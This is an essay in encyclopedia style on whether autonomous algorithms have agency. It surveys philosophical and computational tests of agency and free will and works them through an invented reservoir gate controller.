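# Whether autonomous algorithms that act in the world hold a share of agency

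## The question: delegation, autonomy and agency

Machine agency is a topic in the philosophy of action and the philosophy of technology. It concerns computer programs that select and carry out actions in the world, such as software that drives taxis, trades shares, books flights or runs industrial plants. Some philosophers and computer scientists regard such a program as an agent that has its own part in what happens. Others regard it as a complicated instrument through which its makers and users act. The two sides can disagree about this even when they agree on exactly how the program works.

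The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. Acting here must mean more than having effects. Every cause acts on something in a loose sense, as fire acts on the log it burns, but ants building a nest act in a sense that fire does not, a contrast that opens the encyclopedia's *Action* entry. So if a program has a share of agency in an outcome, that share must be more than its share in causing the outcome.

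### Activation, automation, delegation, autonomy

Someone who activates a pump by pressing its start button decides that it should run now. With automation, nobody has to make that decision each time. A motion-sensitive light switch, for example, turns on the lamp whenever somebody walks past. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) use the light switch as an example of the most minimal kind of agency, one fixed response to one kind of stimulus, and add that nobody thinks it has much agency.

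Delegation is handing a task to another, who chooses how to carry it out within limits. A taxi passenger delegates when she names a destination and leaves the route to the driver. A driverless taxi seems much the same to the passenger, and Chai and Railton point out that such taxis would be useless to the public if riders had to specify every action on the way. Operational autonomy is running without step-by-step human direction, as a welding robot does when it works through the night in a locked factory.

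The welding robot also shows why operational autonomy and delegation need separate names. If its engineers fixed every movement beforehand, the robot runs alone but has no latitude, meaning that they left it no alternative actions. A coding assistant that devises its own solution but stops for a programmer's approval before each change has plenty of latitude and little operational autonomy.

"Autonomy" is the least settled of these terms. In philosophy it traditionally means self-government, living by a law one gives oneself. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention, so a program with low autonomy pauses often for approval. In the most widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead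 of its own perception and learning. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports no consensus on how to define either agency or autonomy. It uses the two words almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency that its experiments vary.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of autonomy, based on who holds the mandate, the authority under which a program acts. If an owner sets the program's goals and can still revoke or override them, the program is a delegate, however long it runs unattended. It is autonomous only when nobody holds such authority. This definition separates running unattended from being free of anyone's authority, which the everyday word "autonomy" blurs. Oddly, though, two copies of one program, running the same code on the same data, would differ in autonomy if the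 owner of one had given up the power to stop it. Autonomy in this sense describes people's authority over a program and leaves open whether anything the program does counts as acting.

### Three senses of "agent"

In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts for someone else, the principal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, which describes a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other consents. Read literally, this excludes software, because both parties must be persons and both must agree. The economic concept is less demanding. Principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party delegates work to another who has different incentives and information, and Kolt applies it to software.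 His example is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves much unspecified, including which platforms the agent may use, how often it should ask for consent, and whether it may delegate work to other agents.

In computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The term usually refers to programs and robots, but the definition also covers people. Russell and Norvig's rational agent uses everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge its makers built in to select the action with the best expected score on its performance measure. This definition doesn't require an inner life, and under looser ones a thermostat is an agent. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, therefore distinguishes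 "agentic AI" as a technical term from any philosophical notion of moral or epistemic agency.

In philosophy, an agent is usually defined as a being that acts intentionally. A hermit who builds himself a hut is an agent in this sense, but not in the legal sense, because he isn't acting on anyone else's behalf. An estate agent selling a house fits all three descriptions, and cases like this may be why people confuse them so easily.

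In May 2026, philosophers and AI researchers met at a symposium of the Canadian AI consortium IVADO to find out whether they meant the same thing by "agency". According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the AI safety researcher Tegan Maharaj attributed many of the disagreements to translation between technical and philosophical vocabularies, while the philosopher of mind Anandi Hattiangadi held that large language models are not agents in any meaningful sense because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If Hattiangadi is right, agreeing to use the philosophical sense of the word will not end the dispute, because people can still disagree about whether a machine has these mental states.

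### The standard account of action

The philosophical sense of agency rests on two ideas. The first, which the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and the American Donald Davidson shared, is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception. It treats intentional action as the basic notion and closely ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason. The second is Davidson's (2001) view, in *Essays on Actions and Events*, that one action can have several descriptions. If someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside, Davidson counts one action. She flipped the switch intentionally, so the event is an action, and alerting the prowler is also something she did, though not intentionally.

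The other part, a causal theory, is Davidson's alone. In a 1963 paper, which opens that volume, he argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, even a passing whim) and believes that this action is of that kind. This attitude and belief together form the primary reason for the action, which is also its cause. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and goes to the barber. In a variation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain the argument, he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that the barber sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If he went because he wanted the haircut, something must distinguish that reason from the one he had but did not act on, and Davidson could see nothing except causation that would. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response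 to Davidson's challenge*, credits Davidson with making the causal theory the dominant view.

Anscombe did not hold this view. Davidson lists her book *Intention* in his first footnote among the works he was arguing against, and her account became the basis of the main rival to his. For her, an intentional action is marked by a special kind of knowledge that the agent has of what she is doing, which she does not get by watching herself.

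On the standard account, an action is a piece of behaviour that the agent's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Most philosophers would now add intentions to these causes. The dđcondition "in the right way" is there because of a case Davidson himself described. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man hanging on his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the movement, yet he did not let go intentionally. One popular repair requires the mental states to guide the movement while it happens, so that the behaviour would adjust if conditions changed. The climber's movement fails this requirement because his hands would have slipped in the same way on a stickier rope.

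Machines can meet the added requirement of continuous adjustment to conditions more easily than one might expect, because engineers build controllers to do this. The standard account's requirement of "beliefs and desires" is harder for a program to meet. Whether a program has any depends on what it takes to have them, and philosophers propose very different tests for that.

### Agency without responsibility

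Maharaj's position at the symposium goes back to a paper with twenty-one co-authors. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They offer no definition of agency. They name four characteristics and hold that a system has more agency the more of them it shows, especially in combination:

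- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions for reaching it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if its makers had designed or trained it for some quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

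When someone uses a search engine for a literature review, for example, they type the queries, pick the papers and write the text themselves, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic.

They treat autonomy as distinct from agency and closest to directness of impact. Many factory robots, they write, are highly autonomous but have no agency, since they work strictly inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. This fits a little awkwardly with treating agency as a matter of degree, since a robot that works unattended towards a fixed end should then score low rather than zero. But the distinction between autonomy and agency is sound, and the welding robot illustrated it.

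Chan and colleagues also separate agency from responsibility. They write that calling a system an agent "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". Similarly, an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm, even though the employee is an agent. Other writers had called AI agency a myth because talk of what "the AI" did hides human decisions and human labour, which is often badly treated. Chan and colleagues accept all of these criticisms but still defend the idea of machine agency. They argue that people who rule it out in advance will not notice when they are giving up their own agency to machines.

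This is a good reason to look closely at what such systems do, but a weak reason to believe that they are agents in the philosophical sense. The paper does not use it to argue that they are. It expressly sets aside consciousness and moral agency, and a system meets its test of goal-directedness merely by behaving *as if* it had an objective. Lack of full human control does not settle whether a system is an agent either, because nobody fully controls the weather, which is not an agent.

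### The gate controller

An invented case gives the question something to work on. A reservoir lies above a town, and farmers depend on it for irrigation. A program, the gate controller, operates the reservoir's gate. Every hour it takes the latest forecast of inflow and estimates, for each of five gate settings from shut to fully open, the flood damage *D* and the lost irrigation water *L* that would follow, both in thousands of euros. It discards any setting that would take the reservoir above a maximum water level. From the rest it selects the one with the lowest value of

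*w* × *D* + (1 − *w*) × *L*

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. An elected council sets *w* and the maximum level. The town wants a high *w*, the farmers want a low one, and better forecasts would not reconcile them.

Suppose heavy rain is coming and the gate has two possible settings. With the gate a quarter open, the controller predicts 40 of flood damage and 10 of lost water. With it three-quarters open, the controller predicts 10 of flood damage and 50 of lost water, because so much of the reservoir drains before the dry season. The setting with the lower score is used. At *w* = 0.5, the quarter-open setting scores 25 against 30, so the gate opens a quarter of the way. At *w* = 0.7, it scores 31 against 22, so the gate opens three-quarters of the way. The two settings score the same at *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. Nobody on the council ordered either setting, and probably nobody on the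 council could have predicted that morning which one would be in use by noon.

An engineer activated the controller once. Since then the council has delegated the hourly setting to it, at least in the sense in which passengers delegate to a driverless taxi, and it runs with operational autonomy. The council keeps the mandate, since it can change *w* or switch the program off. The controller is an agent by the textbook definition in computer science. It is not one under the Restatement, because it cannot consent to anything. That leaves the philosophical sense, and the case for it runs like this:

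1. A system that represents its surroundings and selects actions to reach a goal is an agent.
2. The gate controller really does select.
3. Its goal is its own, in the sense that agency requires.
4. When an outcome depends on what an agent selects, that agent has a share of agency in the outcome.

So the gate controller has a share of agency in what happens to the town and the farms.

Premise 1 has respectable support. At the IVADO symposium, the ethicist Dominic Martin proposed a similarly broad conception of agency, consisting of representation, motivational states such as goals, and the capacity to act based on both. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that even a robot vacuum cleaner has some claim to agency if it maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty. A sceptic will reply to premise 2 that the council and the engineers did all the selecting when they set the formula,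 and that the program only works out what they chose.

If any goal counted, premises 1 and 2 would be enough to show that the controller is an agent. The argument includes premise 3 because many philosophers accept premise 1 only for a system that pursues ends of its own. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre took this position at the symposium, arguing that today's AI systems interact and adapt but that people assign their goals from outside. Jeff Sebo, on the same panel, warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, whose aims depend a good deal on biology and upbringing.

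The word "agent" must also keep the same meaning from premise 1 to premise 4. In the computing sense, premise 1 is close to true by definition, but premise 4 can then establish only that a piece of software contributes causally. In the philosophical sense, premise 4 is much more plausible, but premise 1 is contested.

People sometimes express this conclusion by saying that the program has a stake in the decision, but "stake" can mean either a share in making a decision or an interest in how it turns out. A juror, for example, has a share in the verdict but should have no personal interest in it, while the defendant has an interest but no share. The conclusion above is only that the gate controller has a share in the decision, while the townspeople and the farmers have an interest in the outcome.

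Some philosophers deny that something with no interests at all can have a share of agency. According to Facal, Xabier Barandiaran told the symposium that genuine agents are entities for whom certain outcomes matter, and that current AI systems are not genuine agents. The juror is not a counterexample, because many things matter to her even though she has nothing to gain or lose from this verdict.

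## Tests that tell an agent from a mechanism

Under premise 1, a system is an agent if it represents its surroundings and selects actions to reach a goal. A room thermostat seems to qualify, because its sensor reading represents the room's temperature and it switches the heating on or off to keep that temperature near a set value. But hardly anyone thinks a thermostat acts in the sense that ants building a nest do. So premise 1 is either too generous or needs a stricter reading, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests that might supply one.

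### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people work from the laws of physics and the thing's make-up. From the design stance, they assume it will do what it was built to do, as when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Only the intentional stance is practical against a chess program, because no human opponent can trace the program's calculations. Any decent player, however, can expect it to take an undefended queen.

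Dennett held that a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps people predict or explain what the system does, and that there is no deeper fact to look for. If he is right, programs can quite easily meet the standard account's requirement that agents have beliefs and desires.

If predictive success is all there is to having beliefs, then a thermostat has beliefs, because anyone can predict it by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is at 17. This is the usual objection to the theory, and many people take it as a refutation. But *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reports that Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

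He then needs a reason to stop there, because goals are easy to ascribe. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that one could credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also cite a result from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward. If the reward is always zero, every behaviour earns the maximum, so any behaviour is consistent with pursuing some reward.

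For Dennett, ascribing desires to a thing is justified only if it helps explain or predict what the thing does. Someone who explains a thrown stone's fall by its wish to reach the ground must also explain why it wishes to follow a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path without any wishes. But usefulness varies with the user. A heating engineer with a wiring diagram doesn't need to ascribe desires to a thermostat, though the family living with it might find it useful to do so.

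### Levels of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, built this relativity into their definition. Their "level of abstraction" is the set of features that an observer chooses to track. At a given level, a system is an agent if it is

- interactive: it responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- autonomous: it can change state without a stimulus;
- adaptable: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

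They require no mental states, no free will and no responsibility.

The gate controller gets different results at different levels of abstraction. Suppose the farmers can see only the water level and the position of the gate. The gate responds to the water, so the controller is interactive. Sometimes the gate moves although the water level has not changed, which looks like autonomy. Since the spring it has opened wider than it used to at the same water level, which looks like adaptability. The engineers can also see the inflow forecast and the weight *w*. They can see that a new forecast prompted each movement the farmers could not explain, and that the change in the spring happened because the council raised *w* from 0.5 to 0.7. At the engineers' level of abstraction, the controller is therefore interactive but not autonomous or adaptable.

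*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, contrasts the user's view of a program with the designer's. It argues that a program running on a table of rules it cannot modify is not a moral agent when viewed from the designer's level.

It seems wrong that a system should gain agency because its observers know less about it. But a more detailed description can also make people no longer count as agents. If it included every nerve signal and everything that reaches the senses, it might show a stimulus for each of a person's movements. So if people are agents, the most detailed level of description can't always be the right one.

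### An agent model against a device model

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records what a system does and compares two groups of hypotheses. Device models link inputs directly to outputs ("if the temperature is below the set value, start heating"). Agent models name a goal and predict the outputs that would serve it, with some allowance for mistakes. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

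*P*(agent | behaviour) = *P*(behaviour | agent) / [*P*(behaviour | agent) + *P*(behaviour | device)]

Suppose an observer watches the reservoir gate for a day, and its movements are eight times as likely under the agent models as under the device models. If the observer started at even odds, the probability that the controller is an agent is now 8/(8 + 1), or 8/9. A second day with the same ratio would raise it to 64/65. An observer who started at a probability of one in ten would be at 0.47 after the first day, so the starting odds matter a good deal while the record is short.

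Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their device models predicted each move from the previous move and whatever lay directly ahead. In their agent models, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times more likely under the agent models. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times more likely under the device models. The triangle was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. Because the calculation allows no third possibility, it gave random movement a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, though neither group of models explained that movement well.

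A triangle that followed the walls also counted as a device. The paper argues that a simple rule about turning explains the triangle's movement better than a desire to avoid walls, though it admits that the second explanation is tempting. This result is weaker than it looks because the agent models contained only four goals, one for each balloon, so the comparison never included a goal about walls.

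Describing a thermostat as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a mechanism, so Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge". Their clearest example of an agent is a network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes six words and predicts its behavior quite well.

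The gate controller is hard to classify with this test. Someone who considers only rules such as "open halfway when the water is above 12 metres" will predict it badly, and will do much better by supposing that it tries to keep flood damage and lost water low. An engineer with the source code has a device model that predicts perfectly and is hardly longer than the agent model, because the code contains the scoring formula. Orseau and colleagues recognise the general problem. If the device models include every possible program, they also include programs that compute what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

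### Changing what the actions do

The calculation also uses only what the system actually did. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any agent could. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise this example against Orseau and colleagues and propose testing what the system would do in other circumstances. They call a system an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does. The rock is not an agent by this test, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

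Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has the chance to learn this, it will head left. If they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, a mouse that learns this will head left to land on the right.

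Further experiments can show the mouse's goal. Once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always responds in the best possible way.

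A thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold.

For the gate controller, suppose the farmers dig a canal that catches some of the released water. The canal reduces the loss of irrigation water with the gate three-quarters open from 50 to 20. At *w* = 0.5, that setting should now score 15, against 25 for the quarter-open one, so the gate should open wider. The controller fails the test because its model of the reservoir contains no canal, and it keeps the gate a quarter open. A version that regularly used measurements to re-estimate how much water the farms lose at each setting would detect the canal's effect and change its policy. It would pass, although the two versions might have moved the gate identically for years before the canal existed.

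In an intermediate case, an engineer adds the canal to the model, and within the hour the controller opens the gate wider. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if someone suitably informed them of the change, so getting the information from another person does not rule out agency. Under this definition, it is unclear whether the engineer informs the controller or rebuilds it. A defender of machine agency could reasonably say that editing a file is how one tells a program something.

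### Counting the designer

The thermostat's result changes if its designers count as part of the system. The designers would have built the device differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues classify the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They reason the same way about programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it adapts to the environment, but the finished policy alone generally is not, because it is usually frozen.

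They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But the wider boundary weakens the argument about the gate controller, because if a system passes only when its makers are included, the agency may be entirely theirs. The council, the engineers and the program together would certainly respond to the canal. A carpenter and a hammer would also pass together, yet nobody infers that the hammer has a share of agency in making the table.

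Another limit of the method is that it assigns all decisions to a single agent when a human and a robot pursue exactly the same objective. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error for future work to correct. With this method, it would be hard to distinguish a controller that pursues only the objective its council gave it from an extension of the council.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to giving a yes-or-no verdict on agency. In the method of Kenton and colleagues, some variables describe events, such as where the mouse goes, and others describe the rules behind those events. The later paper points out that their algorithm finds an agent when a model includes the variables for rules and none when it leaves them out, although the two models are essentially the same. It proposes a continuous measure instead, based on how accurately one can predict behaviour by supposing that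 it serves a goal. This removes one arbitrary choice but relies again on prediction, which Kenton and colleagues had wanted to supplement.

### Does a frame of reference make agency unreal?

Abel and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that agency is always relative to a reference frame. They start from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and two co-authors. An agent must have a boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that applying each condition requires a prior commitment, and that the four commitments together form the reference frame.

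Boundaries are the easiest case. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may treat it as part of the body or as an object in the hand. A bird flapping its wings seems to move itself and a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not, but Kenton and colleagues concede that their verdicts on the source of action depend on which variables the modeller includes. Testing for goals requires a principle that separates meaningful goals from empty ones, because even a rock trivially "aims" to roll downhill. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if every new output counts, but never adapts if only a new rule does.

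Abel and colleagues argue informally, without a mathematical definition of a frame or a proof, and they leave open how to choose among frames. It is still plausible that agency is relative to a frame, but that would not settle whether agency is real. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the track, and both are real. However, physics has exact rules for converting one speed into the other, and no such rules exist for agency.

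Abel and colleagues also call the commitments "arbitrary", which is more worrying. If every frame were equally good, anyone could decide whether the gate controller is an agent by choosing a frame. But the question being asked often settles which frame is suitable. To find out whether the program has a part in the outcome besides the parts of the council and the engineers, we have to draw the boundary around the program alone. Within that boundary, whether the controller would respond to the canal without help is a matter of fact, and an observer can get it wrong. Frame-dependence also gives no special reason to doubt that machines are agents, since the argument applies equally to people.

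### A profile with five dimensions

Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, drops the single verdict. He agrees with Dennett about the minimal form of goals but, in line with Dennett's later work, takes them to consist in objective patterns of behaviour, which don't exist merely relative to an interpreter. He then describes a system's agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is minimal if the system seeks or maintains certain states in many situations. It is high if the system represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, calculates the expected value of each action, and selects the best.
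- Autonomy is minimal if the system starts its own behaviour, and high if it also relies more on learning than on what its makers built in.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's mediation.
- Planning requires at least a learned sensitivity to steps that are useful only for what they make possible later.
- Acting for reasons, which Dung calls intentionality, requires states that function as beliefs, and perhaps the ability to reflect on one's reasons and to endorse or revise them.

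None of the five requires consciousness. Only minimal goal-directedness is necessary to be an agent at all. A pocket calculator lacks it because it doesn't keep seeking out any state.

The table below shows roughly what Dung's criteria suggest for each system, though Dung doesn't score these systems himself. The language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop and gives it tools, such as a web browser, so it can complete multi-step tasks.

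| Dimension | Thermostat | Gate controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | High | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | Minimal | Minimal | Varies with how it starts and how much it learns |
| Efficacy | High, in one room | High, unless an operator supervises | Varies with its tools and supervision |
| Planning | None | None | Yes |
| Acting for reasons | No | No | Disputed |

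The gate controller scores surprisingly high on goal-directedness because it rates the settings every hour, which is almost exactly what Dung's higher level requires. Dung says it is unclear how many animals do this, so the controller, which uses only a few lines of arithmetic, may score higher than some animals on the most basic dimension of agency. This could be a discovery about the controller, or a sign that the criterion identifies a method of calculation that is little evidence of agency by itself.

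The controller's zero for planning is odd too, since it looks ahead by holding back water for the dry season. It scores zero because Dung counts only what a system has learned, and engineers programmed this behavior in. A version trained on a simulated reservoir could score above zero while moving the gate in exactly the same way. Dung wants his account to be neutral about where agency comes from, and giving learning this special role seems to conflict with that aim.

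Dung observed that ChatGPT acts only when somebody prompts it, and that a language model with no additions can only produce text. Tools let a model do more than produce text, and a standing task lets it act without a new prompt each time. Whether such an agent acts for reasons is the hardest to judge. The agent can write a sensible justification for each step, but the text alone does not show that those reasons produced the step. Dung counts verbal reasoning as a clue, alongside methods for tracking a system's internal representations.

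Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The gate controller with no operator therefore ranks above the thermostat. The rule can't rank the controller against a closely supervised language-model agent, because the agent plans better but is less able to affect the world without help.

Choosing different dimensions would give a different result. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight, including embodiment, and applies them to a program that recommends videos. The program rates very high on goal-directedness but very low on embodiment and on reflecting about its goals. Crook concludes that such systems are neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents.

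Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object to using a profile because they think having some agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent. For them, an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent always depends partly on what that individual has learned and achieved. The gate controller has no such history, since last year's flood makes no difference to its formula. They judged that the best language models of the time were not yet agents, but thought that combining them with further components might produce one.

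### Modelling what one could do

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in the journal *Mind & Language*, returns to a single criterion. It proposes that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. These models represent what would happen if the system did one thing or another, including things it never does. The article calls this property "super-explanatory", meaning that it accounts for the other features agents share. The definition draws on computational neuroscience and deliberately covers artificial as well as natural agents.

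The thermostat fails the 2026 criterion because nothing in it represents what would happen if the heating stayed off. The gate controller seems to pass, because every hour it works out the consequences of settings that it then rejects. It failed the test of Kenton and colleagues, which requires a system's policy to keep up with what its actions really do, in this case to the canal. The 2026 criterion, at least as stated, requires only that the system model what its actions would do. The controller's result also depends on what the criterion means by "make". The controller makes its hourly predictions, but it does so using a model that engineers made. If an agent has to build the model itself, only the version of the controller that re-estimates the effects of its settings has much of a claim to be one.

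A thin test of agency looks only at behaviour or computation, and all the formal tests above are thin. Knowing that a system passes one is useful, because people can then use its goal to predict what it will do, even in situations nobody has yet observed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil note that people who own a cat that likes pushing things off tables stop leaving mugs there. The farmers can likewise adjust to the gate controller by moving their pumps off the low ground when they hear that the council has raised *w*.

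Premise 1 is defensible in this thin sense, and the gate controller, or at least its self-correcting version, satisfies it. But premise 4 does not follow. Being able to predict a system's selections from a goal does not show that the system chose them, that the goal is its own, or, as biological accounts of agency would add, that anything is at stake for it. The farmers would have just as good a reason to move their pumps if the controller were only a complex valve. The philosopher Christian List's conditions for free will offer one test of whether a selection is a choice.

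## Whether freedom left by the designers is the program's own choice

Premise 2 holds that the gate controller really does select. Anyone defending it can begin with how much the designers left open. With five settings and one decision an hour, a single day allows 5²⁴ schedules, about 6 × 10¹⁶. Someone who wrote down one schedule a second would need almost two billion years to list them all. The maximum water level removes some. If only three settings are safe during six hours of heavy inflow, 3⁶ × 5¹⁸ schedules remain, about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. (A real count would be messier, because the settings that are safe at noon depend on how much water the gate let out in the morning.)

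The remaining schedules make up the program's latitude, which is enormous, but having latitude is not the same as choosing. Suppose the council switches the program off and pays an attendant to roll a die every hour. The die has five equally likely results, one for each setting, and the attendant rerolls whenever a result would take the water above the maximum. The gate has the same latitude as before and is harder to predict, since knowing the forecast no longer helps, yet nobody would say that the die chooses the settings.

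Unlike the die, the controller compares the effects of the settings, and the comparison determines where the gate goes. A sceptic can grant this and still deny that the controller chooses, because once the forecast has arrived, the formula permits only one setting, ties aside. Part of the dispute is about the word "can". List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, borrows the linguist Angelika Kratzer's idea that "can" always means "can, in view of" something that speakers often leave unsaid. In view of its machinery, the gate can take any of five settings. In view of the maximum level it can perhaps take three, and in view of the forecast, the formula and *w* it can take only one. To show that the controller has a choice, a defender needs a good reason to set some of these facts aside.

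### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has free will if and only if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. He doesn't require the power to break the laws of nature, or control over everything that formed one's character, because judges require neither when they distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. He doesn't require consciousness either. A strong reading of premise 2 needs exactly this capacity to choose between options and control the resulting action.

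An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of possible states. The controller has both by these definitions, since its forecast represents the coming inflow and its formula ranks the outcomes. List uses Dennett's intentional stance to test whether a system is an intentional agent, but he treats the stance's success as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett often treats it as the definition. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having one isn't what makes them able to.

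Dennett sometimes dropped the second condition, alternative possibilities. His example was Martin Luther, who reportedly refused to retract his criticism of the Church with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other", yet still seems to have acted freely. List replies that Luther could have retracted, though only by abandoning his values. He also argues that intentional explanation presupposes options. A political scientist who explains why people voted for one party assumes that they could have voted for another, and that they compared the parties based on their preferences and chose one as a result. The controller's hourly routine fits this pattern well.

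For the third condition, a system's intentional states must be what makes the difference to its actions. List spells this out for a person with two counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if things were otherwise:

1. If the person did not have the mental state, they would not perform the action.
2. If they had the mental state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

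A committee member intends to vote "yes" and raises an arm. The arm would have stayed down without that intention, and it would go up again if the member had the same intention on another occasion. A description of every neuron would be too detailed to show what mattered.

On the wet morning, *w* was 0.7 and the gate opened three-quarters of the way. If the forecast had been drier, and the predicted flood damage with the gate a quarter open had been 10 instead of 40, the quarter-open setting would have scored 10. The three-quarters setting would have scored at least 15, because the lost water alone adds 0.3 × 50. So without the forecast of heavy rain, the gate would have opened only a quarter of the way. It would also have opened only that far if the council had left *w* at 0.5. The first counterfactual therefore holds for both the forecast, which resembles a belief, and *w*, which resembles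 a goal. The second counterfactual also holds, because if the engineers move the program to another computer, with different voltages in different chips, the same forecast and the same *w* still open the gate three-quarters of the way.

On this test, the controller's forecast and goal control the gate in a way that nothing about the die controls its result. But List asks whether a system's behavior is sometimes better explained by its representations and goals than by its underlying algorithm, and for the controller the two explanations are almost the same, because the forecast and *w* are variables in the algorithm.

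### Fixed circuits and open options

Most programs are deterministic, meaning that the same internal state and input always lead to the same next state, which seems to leave no room for alternative possibilities. One traditional reply is that an agent could have done otherwise if she would have succeeded had she tried. List rejects this as too easy, because it implies that a person has alternatives even when an obsession makes it impossible for her to try them. Programs would also meet this condition too easily, since the gate would have opened less if *w* had been lower, and something similar is true of any valve with a dial.

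List's own answer relies on levels of description. A world is deterministic if any two of its possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree ever after. If *h* and *h′* are histories, and *hₜ* and *h′ₜ* are the parts of them up to time *t*, then

if *hₜ* = *h′ₜ*, then *h* = *h′*.

A diner is wondering what to drink. Countless arrangements of her neurons would count as wondering, but for simplicity we can assume there are only three, *a*, *b* and *c*. By the laws of physics, *a* and *b* lead to her ordering water, and *c* leads to her ordering wine. Each arrangement has only one possible future, but the state of wondering has two because it covers all three arrangements. So a world can be deterministic at the level of physics and still allow more than one future at the level at which psychologists and economists explain what people do. List argues that this second level is the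 one that matters for free will. The best theories of human action have to include options, and he thinks the best theories of a domain are the best guide to what exists in it.

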